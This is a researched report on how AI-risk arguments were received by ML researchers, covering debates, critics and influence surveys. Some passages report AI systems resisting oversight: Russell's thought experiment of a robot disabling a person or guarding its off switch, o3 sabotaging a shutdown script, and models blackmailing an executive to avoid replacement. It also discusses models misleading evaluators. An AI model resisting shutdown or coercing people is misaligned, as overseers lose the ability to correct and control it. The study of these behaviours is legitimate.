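Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity with no upper limit. Bostrom expects that once a machine reaches human level, people can make it superintelligent by making it bigger and faster. Davis replied that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do in ten times as long. He also argued that a bigger brain does not always bring more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse.

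MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Davis attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom made. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite or make a machine omnipotent, or that general intelligence would be easy to build. This is fair, but it doesn't answer Davis's question about how much power extra intelligence would bring. Speed can also matter a great deal, since a team that does ten years of weapons research in one year has an advantage over its rivals even if they would eventually make the same discoveries.

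Davis's most interesting objection was that ordinary human morality would be one of the easier things for an AI to learn, and that a machine able to manipulate people would need to understand it anyway. He proposed picking a group of admirable dead people and instructing the AI to do nothing that most of them would seriously have disapproved of. He chose dead people so that the AI couldn't manipulate their preferences.

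Davis was right that an AI could learn a great deal about ordinary moral judgements without anyone solving the philosophy of ethics, as language models did from text. He then wrote that once an AI understood human morality, he could hardly see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. Alignment researchers disagree, because a system can predict what people would disapprove of and still do it.

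Davis was unconvinced by the book, but he did not object to rules that would halt AI research well short of human intelligence. He only thought nobody would need them for a long time.

### The argument about the coffee robot

ML researchers have seldom disputed the case directly in public. One exception is an exchange from around 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had written an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, and that people confuse the two.

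Russell replied with a small mathematical model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Russell gave no numbers, but as an example, the coffee could be worth 100 points and the chance of the person switching the robot off could be 1 percent.

| Robot's choice | Expected points |
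|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.99 × 100 = 99 |
| Disable the person | 100 |
| Disable the person, if doing so costs 2 points | 100 − 2 = 98 |
| Disable the person, if designers subtract 1,000 points for harm | 100 − 1,000 = −900 |
| Block the off switch without harming anyone | 100 |

The robot disables the person to gain a single point, although nobody gave it any emotions or a survival instinct.

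Zador answered that attacking people is risky because they would retaliate. This corresponds to the third row, where a small penalty is enough to change the robot's choice. LeCun's main answer corresponds to the fourth row. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and he compared it to building a car without brakes. He also argued that if the safeguards failed, people could correct the objective or build a second machine to stop the first.

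The last row shows why Russell was not satisfied. Zador himself suggested that a very powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field instead of killing anyone. Russell pointed out that this was also an outcome he wanted to avoid. Designers can subtract points for every harm they think of, and the robot may still find one they missed. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. But the company had also noticed the mistake and changed the objective, as LeCun expected people to do.

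Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not. A 99.9 percent success rate is excellent for most ML systems, but with eight billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 8 million expected deaths.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, judges that the exchange didn't significantly change anyone's mind. LeCun had said that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for the machines they were debating, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio changed his research only after using ChatGPT.

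### Speculation and the classic arguments

Many AI researchers had received *Superintelligence* the same way. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction at a time when AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Oren Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex" and later called the worry a fringe argument.

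Melanie Mitchell (2019), a computer scientist then at Portland State University, also applied the criticism to Russell in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. She called the case in both books speculation and rejected the idea of a machine that was brilliant at everything but lacked common sense. In her view, human intelligence can't be separated from emotions, social life and a sense of self. She thought a machine's goals would develop together with its intelligence, so its values and social judgement would restrain it. She expected general AI to take "many decades, if not centuries".

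Her timescale now looks far too long. Language models have gained a wide range of abilities, and a good deal of common sense, without human emotions or a human upbringing. Her point that people can't simply insert goals into an intelligent machine has held up better. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with it, emphasising that engineers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that nobody can predict what goals the machine will end up with.

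Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute examined the same arguments from inside the field in 2020 and accepted part of the criticism. He had found the arguments convincing at first, but later decided that they relied too much on toy thought experiments and on vague concepts such as "optimisation power" and "goals". They also often assumed that a single system would suddenly become far more capable, which he saw no clear reason to expect.

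Garfinkel was particularly doubtful about reasoning from the range of possible designs, which infers that people will probably build a dangerous machine because most possible goals would make one dangerous. He argued that the process that produces a machine matters more than the number of possible machines. He compared the inference to predicting that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open. Ten windows can be open or closed in 1,024 combinations, and only one has them all closed, yet engineers reliably choose that one. Turner later used a similar argument about networks that learn to add.

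If AI improves gradually, people should see minor versions of a safety problem before catastrophic ones. Garfinkel compared this with climate change, which people have not handled well but at least saw coming. He still considered work on AI among the best ways to improve the long-term future, because the concerns were plausible and few people were working on them. But some of the newer arguments existed only in a couple of recent blog posts, and he wasn't comfortable with people changing careers on that basis.

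Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann partly filled this gap with *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, first released in 2022. They asked what could happen if companies trained much more capable systems with their existing methods, rather than starting from Bostrom's imagined machines. A model that understands how people evaluate it could learn to earn high scores by misleading them. It could also develop goals of its own during training and carry them into new situations, where gaining power would help it pursue them. They reviewed experiments relevant to each step and presented the work at a leading ML conference. An ML reader can therefore look for the weakest step and test it, though the last steps concern systems that nobody had built.

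### Deceptive machines and human evaluators

Hyvärinen disliked how people in AI safety talked about machines as if they were human. Her course materials described a system that had learned to "deceive" its human evaluators. The example came from the 2017 work in which people chose between pairs of video clips. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it sometimes moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and people rated this highly. Hyvärinen thought the humans had simply labelled the images badly. She wanted to keep such cases separate from deceptive alignment, where the system misleads people on purpose.

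Ngo agreed that the wording was ambiguous and changed the curriculum to say that the robot learned behaviour that misled the evaluator, and that deliberate deception was probably beyond the systems of the time. An experimentalist can measure how often a robot's behaviour misleads people without deciding whether the robot has intentions.

Lawrence had raised a related problem in *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), an unpolished first draft. He complained that Bostrom gives machines human qualities when this makes a scenario more menacing, but relies on their inhuman speed and connections when those better suit his argument. Lawrence thought this might be unintentional and blamed the lack of a clear definition of intelligence.

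### Alarm and outsiders

Lawrence was also franker in his draft about the book's author. He noted that Bostrom was a philosopher with no background in ML, but that people quoted him "as gospel" on the subject. He added that technical terms such as "Bayesian rational agent" might impress general readers, but experts could see Bostrom using them loosely and so trusted his technical arguments less. In the published review, Lawrence welcomed philosophers to the debate, but he compared the book to preparing for doomsday and warned that such images could distract people from present dangers. Zador made a similar point about killer robots.

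An author's profession and tone can determine whether a busy researcher examines an argument at all, though they don't show whether it is sound. Russell answered the complaint about outsiders as fully as any author could. Hyvärinen and her friend gave him credit for this, but LeCun and Mitchell still rejected his argument. So Bostrom's background was probably not the main obstacle for established researchers.

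### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares took the opposite approach in their 2025 book, which had a more alarming title and no senior ML researcher as an author. It became a New York Times bestseller. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the book's endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Mark Ruffalo. These names might help with the public, the book's intended audience, but they give an ML researcher little reason to trust its technical claims.

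*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is one of the most direct replies, written by the three founders of Mechanize, an AI company. The title of the book they were answering led them to expect plenty of evidence, but they found vague theory illustrated with long parables and analogies. They have a commercial interest in the answer, and they replied partly because critics had told them that their own work would destroy the world. Even so, many experimentalists would share their complaint about evidence.

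Some reviewers without a stake in an AI company made similar criticisms. Clara Collier, who is not an ML researcher, wrote in *More Was Possible* that the book has premises it doesn't fully explain and examples that don't quite make sense. She also observed that AI had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's core story had stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that the dangers of superintelligence don't depend on how people build it, but she asked why, in that case, they spend so much of the book on how present-day systems work.

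The LessWrong post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the demand for tests with an argument close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. The post says that an AI people can safely test has no realistic chance of taking over, while the AI that matters will have one. This argument can't persuade someone who wants evidence before accepting the danger.

Alex Loftus, a doctoral student who studies the inner workings of neural networks, explained this resistance in a comment on a similar argument. He wrote that shutting down a language model is very easy because the user just presses a button, and the model doesn't know in advance that this will happen. He distrusted arguments that required him to stop extrapolating from real systems and instead imagine one with all the properties that real systems lack.

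By then, however, researchers had begun to test how real systems respond to being shut down. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems, warned it that a script might shut down its computer before it finished, and told it to allow this. The model sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. The same year, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, working as email agents in a fictional firm, sometimes blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them.

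The Palisade result resembles Russell's coffee robot, because the model stayed on to finish a task and nobody had programmed it to survive. Both experiments also produced the kind of minor failures that Garfinkel expected to see first. Neither refutes Loftus, since the researchers could have stopped the models at any time, and both teams had designed situations that made bad behaviour likely. But critics can no longer object that the concern lacks experimental evidence.

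The 2025 New York Times opinion essay *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* takes this position. The essayist dismisses the book's methods as philosophy and "sensationalist fables" but finds professional evaluators' results just as frightening. Someone with these views would be counted as a critic of the book despite sharing its concern.

### Objections to the agenda papers

Hyvärinen found *Concrete Problems* too ordinary. She expected industry to solve the problems in the paper anyway, and she was partly right, since companies adopted learning from human feedback to make chatbots more useful. But companies have less incentive to look for failures that customers can't see, such as a system that behaves well only while someone is checking, than to fix the ones that annoy customers. The paper covers scalable oversight, but a reader who doesn't know why Amodei considered it important could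 easily mistake it for routine quality control.

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had almost the opposite complaint. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), they compared the categories Amodei and his colleagues had proposed with real incidents involving AI systems, and agreed that the vocabulary described a range of actual failures. But calling a failure an accident implies that the system departed from what its designers intended, and Raji and Dobbe argued that researchers also need to study the people and institutions around it.

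Suppose a government agency uses software to detect benefit fraud. The software makes about as many mistakes as its designers expected, but the people it wrongly accuses have no way to appeal. The system is working as intended, and a better reward function wouldn't let those people appeal. The agency could prevent much of the harm by hiring staff to review the accusations.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentioned fairness, privacy and policy as related issues but deliberately concentrated on accidents. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" later included some of the wider setting under external safety. A narrow paper gives an ML researcher a clear place to start, but someone who already worries about discrimination or surveillance may conclude from it that people in AI safety don't care about harms that are already happening.

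Amodei would have had difficulty answering both Hyvärinen's objection and Raji and Dobbe's with the same revision. He could have shown Hyvärinen what was at stake by writing about extinction, but that would have brought back the speculation he wanted to avoid. To satisfy Raji and Dobbe, he would have needed to write more about institutions, which many ML researchers have no training to study.

### Why unpersuaded readers leave few records

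Hyvärinen was scared to share her account with strangers. She thought people might be angry with her for disliking *Superintelligence*, and that nobody would want to work with her if she later changed her mind. She asked her friends whether they would still be her friends if she decided AI safety wasn't important, and after a conversation of several hours they said yes. Someone with no friends in effective altruism would have had much less reason to spend three years on the question. If she had lost interest for good when she returned *Superintelligence* to the library in 2019, no one would know she had opened it. Her friend the algorithms researcher appears in the record only because she wrote down what he told her.

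Garfinkel noticed the same gap among experts. Very few sceptics had worked through the classic arguments and written out their disagreements point by point. A researcher who finds a book silly has little to gain from spending a month on a rebuttal. Those who do write are often established professors, such as Davis and Mitchell, or people whose work is under attack, such as the founders of Mechanize. Most published objections therefore come from people unlike the typical ML researcher who dismissed the case and returned to their own work.

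Much of the detailed criticism comes from inside the field. Quintin Pope, who had helped start Turner's change of view, put the risk of doom at around 5 percent in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He observed that outsiders tend to attack the general plausibility of a belief rather than the insiders' specific arguments. Insiders can then dismiss the outsiders as uninformed, which gives the outsiders even less reason to write.

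Unpersuaded readers can influence other people without publishing anything. One member of Hyvärinen's group told her they took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it was important. She was still trying to make up her mind at the time. When she asked her convinced friends what they had read beforehand, most said they had always thought AI risk was important and had started reading for that reason.

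## Surveys of what influenced people already in the field

The individual accounts come from a few dozen people, and an interviewer or grant-maker chose many of them. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has twice surveyed a few hundred people. Its staff wanted to know which projects to fund, so they asked about organisations, events and friends as well as books and blogs. The results show how texts compare with other influences among people close to the funder, but they reveal much less about ML researchers in particular.

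### Who answered in 2020

In the autumn of 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take its first survey, and 217 did. Each could claim $200 for the survey, which probably took about three hours. Staff had asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who were doing or considering work to improve the long-term future. The advisers looked for people whose careers seemed especially valuable and who had mostly come to their attention since mid-2017.

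In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) sorted respondents by the work they seemed likely to do, including technical AI work, AI policy, global priorities research, and efforts to expand the effective altruism movement. Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. About 39 percent of respondents had a doctorate or were working on one. About 68 percent had studied a scientific or technical subject, but this could be biology or engineering. The published figures on influences combine all these groups, so they don't separate ML researchers' answers from policy analysts'.

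Most respondents were also satisfied with the effective altruism community, and Open Philanthropy reports a mean rating of about 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Few people declined the invitation, so the choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem than nonresponse. A professor who took up robustness after reading *Concrete Problems* but had never met anyone connected with Open Philanthropy was unlikely to be invited.

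### How Open Philanthropy measured influence

Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do in the world, compared with people of similar ability and background. A factor could be, for example, a parent, a conversation or a book. They then picked the four that had mattered most, which gave 867 top factors in total.

The survey only then showed them a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism and related ideas. They rated how much each one had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most. None of these questions was specifically about entering AI safety. A respondent might rate OpenAI highly because it had given them a good job, years after something else had made them worry about AI.

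Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into "impact points". An item earned 1 point if it had slightly helped a respondent, 3 if it had helped and 10 if it had helped a lot. The same numbers with a minus sign applied to items that had hindered. Respondents could tick more than one answer for an item, and in that case staff took the average. An invented respondent, a doctoral student in ML, might answer like this:

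| Item | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Helped a lot | 10 |
| University group | Helped | 3 |
| Bostrom's works | Helped | 3 |
| Yudkowsky's works | Helped, but also slightly hindered | (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1 |
| Total | | 17 |

Written works get 4 of this student's 17 points, or 24 percent. If the scale were 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 3 and 10, the same answers would give written works 2.5 of 7.5 points, or 33 percent. Nobody knows how much more "a lot" of help is worth than ordinary help, and Rose acknowledged that others might choose different numbers.

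Open Philanthropy also weighted each respondent by a rough guess at how much good their career would do. Suppose a respondent with a weight of 50 says that Bostrom's works helped a lot (10 points), and another with a weight of 300 says that 80,000 Hours helped (3 points). Bostrom leads 10 to 3 before weighting, but 80,000 Hours leads 900 to 500 after. Weighting had a large effect on OpenAI's score because its employees tended to have high weights and to think well of their employer.

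### Texts compared with organisations and people

Depending on the measure, respondents attributed 60 to 70 percent of the 34 items' influence to organisations, 20 to 30 percent to written works, and 10 to 20 percent to groups and discussion sites. Rose also made a breakdown that included people whom respondents had named as important, using only the question about the top four factors. In that breakdown, organisations had about 40 percent of the influence, named individuals 30 percent, written works 15 percent and groups 10 percent.

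The 15 percent figure covers only the factors that fitted one of these categories, about 38 percent of the 867 top factors. The others included things like a supportive family, an altruistic temperament or the effective altruism community in general. Written works therefore made up only about 6 percent of all the top factors, or roughly 50 mentions from 217 people who could each name four factors, and some of those works had nothing to do with AI.

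Yet Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's works were among the most influential of the 34 items on several measures. So were the works of Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for arguing that people in rich countries should do far more for the global poor and for animals. Each of the three authors influenced the respondents about as much as organisations did. The rankings don't account for cost. This favours the organisations, since a book can keep reaching readers without staff or an office.

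The wording of the question changed the answers considerably. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unaided. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey, and their answers were not anonymous to its staff. Rose also worried that people asked whether an organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it.

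He examined 50 respondents' answers in detail. About a fifth had named one of the listed items among their top four factors, then passed it over for another item when choosing their top three from the list. For example, a researcher could name *Superintelligence* in one answer and prefer 80,000 Hours in a later one. Because answers were this inconsistent, a difference of a few percentage points between two texts would be too small to take seriously.

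### Negative ratings of rationalist works and groups

Ten of the 34 items had ties to the rationalist community, a network of people around LessWrong who try to improve their reasoning. Respondents were more likely to dislike these items than the others, and more likely to report them as a hindrance. Some still had a strong positive effect overall, and respondents liked a few very much. Harm was rare, making up less than 10 percent of the points for nearly all 34 items.

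This pattern is the best sign in either survey that the same source can attract some people and repel others. It probably understates how much sources repel people, because even the respondents who complained had stayed in the field. Rose described the survey as mainly a record of success stories, since anyone wholly put off would never have been invited.

It is less clear what they disliked. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the negative ratings for each of the ten items, which included organisations as well as texts. A respondent could have found a workshop unpleasant, or a forum's commenters rude, and still have agreed with the essays on AI risk. The negative ratings therefore can't show that Yudkowsky's arguments alienate experimentalists, though they are consistent with the reports that his fan fiction puts some newcomers off.

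### First contact and the Wait But Why finding

Respondents also described how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, including Bostrom's work on existential risk. The median respondent was 20 at the time, and the median year was 2015. Open Philanthropy reported that another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36 percent). Rose counted a friend as the main source in about 10 percentage points fewer cases. He credited the book, for example, if a friend had mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in passing and the respondent had then read it and spent months on LessWrong. No individual had introduced more than two of the respondents.

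Open Philanthropy's list of 34 influences did not include Wait But Why, the illustrated blog that made Ondrej Bajgar take AI seriously. Even so, about half as many respondents credited the blog with introducing them as credited Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It was the closest thing to an influence that the staff had overlooked, though only a few respondents considered it important to their careers.

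Two of the blog's posts had introduced people to the field. One was a long explanation of superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and on Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts rapid technological progress. The other was about careers and linked to 80,000 Hours. Readers of the superintelligence post got much of Bostrom's argument without reading his book, so counting only people who name Bostrom leaves out some who were reached by his ideas. That post also had drawings and jokes, like the video that introduced Eddy to *Concrete Problems*. Perhaps an argument reaches more people when someone else retells it entertainingly, but a handful of cases isn't enough to establish that.

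School and university classes also introduced more people to the ideas than Bostrom's own works did, which surprised Rose. Nearly all the classes were in philosophy, and only one was in computer science. Most of these respondents were evidently not ML researchers who had come across a new problem in their own field. Many said elsewhere in the survey that they wished they had heard of the ideas before university, because they would have chosen different subjects.

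### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey with some changes in 2023, and its staff published results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in March 2026. The respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising early-career people. They again listed their four most important influences unprompted, this time on their current career path. The answers were then sorted into categories by hand. The table shows the highest-ranked influences, along with the authors and forum most closely related to the texts this report covers.

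| Influence | Respondents who listed it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

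MacAskill is a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, and Alexander wrote the blog Slate Star Codex until 2020 and now writes its successor, Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky has by far the most mentions of any author, three times as many as Bostrom, but the category doesn't separate his essays on AI from his other essays or the fan fiction. Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, whose stories accompany the results, both started with the fan fiction and came to worry about AI later.

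Bostrom and Ord, who both wrote popular books that treat AI as an existential risk, have 24 mentions between them. Russell isn't in the published list, although *Human Compatible* had been out for more than three years by then, long enough to influence people. His absence is consistent with how few people credit the book when they describe entering the field, but the sample wasn't well suited to finding the AI specialists he hoped to persuade.

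The 2023 sample has the same weakness as the earlier one, perhaps to a greater degree. Staff found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves. If 40 of the 329 respondents had been reached through university groups, and all 40 named their group and none named Yudkowsky, removing them would leave university groups with 42 mentions among 289 respondents, or 15 percent, and Yudkowsky's writing with 13 percent. Most of the gap would disappear. The number actually reached through university groups is unknown, so the order of the top few influences is uncertain.

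The grant-maker who published the results also warned that respondents may have had her team's grantees in mind. About 60 percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. She used the survey to argue that such projects change careers. The figures support that for the people surveyed, but they can't be used to estimate how many others went to the same groups and conferences and lost interest.

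### Why no agenda paper appears

The 2023 list includes no agenda papers, not even *Concrete Problems* or *Unsolved Problems*. This is weaker evidence than it seems that such papers rarely change anyone's career.

For one thing, it leaves out most of the answers. With four choices each, 329 people could have named up to 1,316 influences, but the whole published list, which is longer than the table above, adds up to 426. Some of the omitted answers were things like "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", and others were too rare to include. The smallest categories on the list have five mentions, so four people could have named *Concrete Problems* without it appearing.

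Four people would be only about 1 percent of the 329 respondents, but the sample included policy staff, organisers and others who had no reason to read agenda papers, which are written for technical researchers. If 80 of the respondents did technical research, four mentions would be 5 percent of them, a higher share than Bostrom's writing got in the whole sample. The 12 people who named Bostrom might include eight technical researchers or none, so his share of that group could be higher or lower than 5 percent. Open Philanthropy has the individual answers and could check, but it hasn't released them.

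People may also credit whoever told them about a paper's ideas instead of the paper itself, as Daniel Ziegler's case suggests. Five respondents named the online course AGI Safety Fundamentals, six named MATS, and seven named the ML bootcamps run by Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. Any of them might have got their first research problem there from a teacher or mentor who had read the research agendas.

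Some people do credit a text about a research agenda with influencing a later decision, the choice of what to work on. Evan Hubinger, now an alignment researcher at Anthropic, remembered a set of questions and answers about Christiano's research programme, posted online in 2018, as "a major contributing factor" in his coming to work on it. His comment appears in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The text also helped him understand the programme, but he doesn't mention whether it had anything to do with his becoming interested in AI safety.

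The absence of agenda papers from the results counts against the claim that *Concrete Problems* was the main way into the field for people close to Open Philanthropy. If it had been, dozens of respondents should have named it, as 37 named Yudkowsky's writing. The paper could still have played a smaller role for them, and it could also have had a large influence on academics whom the funder didn't know.

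### Comparing the two years

Bostrom's works were in the top group in 2020 but had only 12 mentions in 2023. This doesn't establish that *Superintelligence* lost influence, because the two surveys' figures aren't directly comparable. Bostrom's place in 2020 rested partly on questions that named him and on weights that favoured people with established careers, while the published figures for 2023 come from unprompted answers alone. Some of the decline may still be real, since new readers in 2023 could choose from more recent books, including Ord's *The Precipice*, which came out only months before the first survey.

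The percentages also have different denominators. In 2020, staff divided the mentions of each influence by the total number of factors respondents listed, while in 2023 they divided by the number of respondents. Yudkowsky's 37 mentions in 2023 equal 11 percent of the number of respondents, but at most about 3 percent of the answers they could have given. Comparing the 11 percent with a share from 2020 would show a large rise that might not be real.

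Despite these differences, groups ranked highly in both surveys when respondents named influences without prompting. Student and local groups ranked level with or above 80,000 Hours in 2020, and university groups ranked first in 2023. However, both surveys drew on the same funder's network, so the agreement could reflect how that network grew.

Rose thought most of the influences in the first survey occurred between 2015 and 2018, when *Superintelligence* was the best-known book on the subject and neither *Human Compatible* nor *Unsolved Problems* had come out. The second survey mostly reflects 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect. The grant-maker believes newcomers now tend to arrive at AI safety directly, whereas many who joined before 2023 found it through effective altruism. If so, effective altruist authors and groups would be less important today than they were in either survey.

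John Wentworth, the researcher who mentored Kidd, described a different route for part of this period. In April 2022 Yudkowsky posted a despairing essay on LessWrong titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Lightcone Infrastructure quotes Wentworth as saying he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered alignment in the following year did so mainly because of that post. Only 11 percent of the 2023 respondents named any of Yudkowsky's writing, which makes such a large effect look doubtful, but many people who started that year were too new to be in the survey.

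Wentworth based his guess on occasional conversations. The people he talked to typically said they hadn't realised how bad things looked, or had assumed that MIRI was dealing with the problem. So they knew about the risk and took it seriously before they read the post. The post may have persuaded them to act, but their accounts are not evidence that a despairing tone can persuade an ML researcher who doubts the whole argument.

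### Surveys of narrower groups

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers, which avoids the mixture of jobs in Open Philanthropy's samples. However, it focused on the researchers' personalities and opinions rather than on what had brought them into the field. One extra question about books and papers would have produced a better sample for this purpose than either of the larger surveys.

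Training programmes survey their former participants, but mainly to find out whether the programme worked. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered a survey in which they could report how the programme had helped them. The most common answers were better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). Successful alumni were more likely to reply. People who apply to MATS usually want to work on AI safety already, so even perfect data on the programme's effects would reveal little about what had convinced them.

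*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that about 68 percent of alumni in an earlier survey had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Heavy use of a forum by researchers is not evidence that the forum recruited them, since someone who posts results there every few months might have entered the field because of a lecture.

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped newcomers, asked people interested in AI safety what would help them. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares 31 academics with 89 people in industry. The academics were much more interested in reading lists, overviews of the field and project ideas, while the industry group was more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships.

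This suggests that university researchers want what agenda papers offer, since those papers are largely lists of project ideas. But there were only 31 of these researchers, and they were already interested in AI safety. The survey's organiser estimated that half of all the respondents came from the audience of Robert Miles, the YouTuber whose video introduced Eddy to *Concrete Problems*. She also recalled that a substantial fraction had asked for help without knowing that it already existed. *Concrete Problems* had been freely available for over four years by then, but some of the academics who wanted project ideas may never have heard of it.

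At least two groups have tried to ask people what first interested them in AI safety. The organisers of one survey, announced on LessWrong in *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, hoped about 100 people would report their first exposure to AI safety, their first impressions, and the arguments they now found convincing. One reader gave up on the form because he had "no clue" when he had first heard of AI safety. He had learned about it gradually and couldn't remember his initial thoughts either. A survey that requires a single starting point will lose people like him or push them to invent one.

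The organisers of Alignment Jam, a series of short research events, ran the other survey. They asked 70 people detailed questions about which arguments for AI risk had convinced them, and offered to share the anonymised results privately. Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey of safety staff at the large AI companies, where many of the field's ML researchers now work.

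## Interviews and reading tests with ML researchers outside the field

Nearly everyone in the influence surveys had already joined the field or was close to it. To find out how other ML researchers respond to the case for AI safety, someone has to present it to researchers chosen without regard to their views. Vael Gates and Collin Burns did this in 2022 with eight short readings and talks. Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, had interviewed 97 AI researchers earlier the same year. Marius Hobbhahn had been having similar conversations with academics in Germany.

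### Eight readings and 28 researchers

Gates and Burns picked authors at random from the 2021 editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three of the main ML conferences. About 28 took part, and each went through all eight items. They rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. On the scale for liking, 1 meant "I hated it" and 7 meant "I loved it".

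The selection favoured short items aimed at ML researchers. Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI* (2022) is a series of blog posts on how to think about risks from future ML systems. Sam Bowman wrote an essay asking other language-processing researchers to engage more with safety, and John Schulman answered common arguments about alignment. Paul Christiano gave a talk surveying current alignment research, and Gates gave one on what AI researchers had said in the interviews. Ajeya Cotra explained why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued in a recorded talk that power-seeking AI systems are an existential risk.

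The eighth item was "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short 2014 essay by Stuart Russell. He argues that a system told to optimise a few quantities will often push everything else to extremes, a point he later developed in *Human Compatible*.

| Item | Place for liking | Place for agreement | Place for informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's series | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates's talk | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
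| Bowman's essay | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| Schulman's answers | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell's essay | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano's talk | 6–7 | Not ranked | 4–7 |
| Cotra's essay | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Carlsmith's talk | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

A range such as 3–5 means that Gates and Burns considered those items roughly tied. Steinhardt's series came first on every question, and Cotra and Carlsmith came last overall. The researchers still found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's or Schulman's, so they evidently learned something from it even though they disagreed with it.

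With so few readers, small differences in average score could easily be due to chance. If the scores for an item have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 28 scores has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √28, or about 0.28. Two items whose averages are a third of a point apart could easily switch order with a new sample of readers.

In their written comments, the researchers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers, and for realism instead of speculation and empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and the emphasis on extinction and fear. Critics of *Superintelligence* had made the same complaints in print, but these readers had no particular reason to write a review. Gates and Burns observed that the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were popular with effective altruists, and concluded that material which appeals to that movement may not work well on ML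 researchers.

### Steinhardt's argument

Steinhardt had co-written both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems*, so he knew this audience. He starts by describing two ways of thinking about risks from ML. In his terms, engineers look at problems that ML systems already have, including minor ones that will probably get worse. Philosophers think about very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.

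Engineers and philosophers both expect misaligned objectives to cause trouble, engineers because of Facebook's recommendation system and philosophers because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. They disagree more about robustness. An engineer may work on a self-driving car that fails in unfamiliar conditions. A philosopher expects more training data to fix the car, and worries about situations where people can't supply the right data even in principle.

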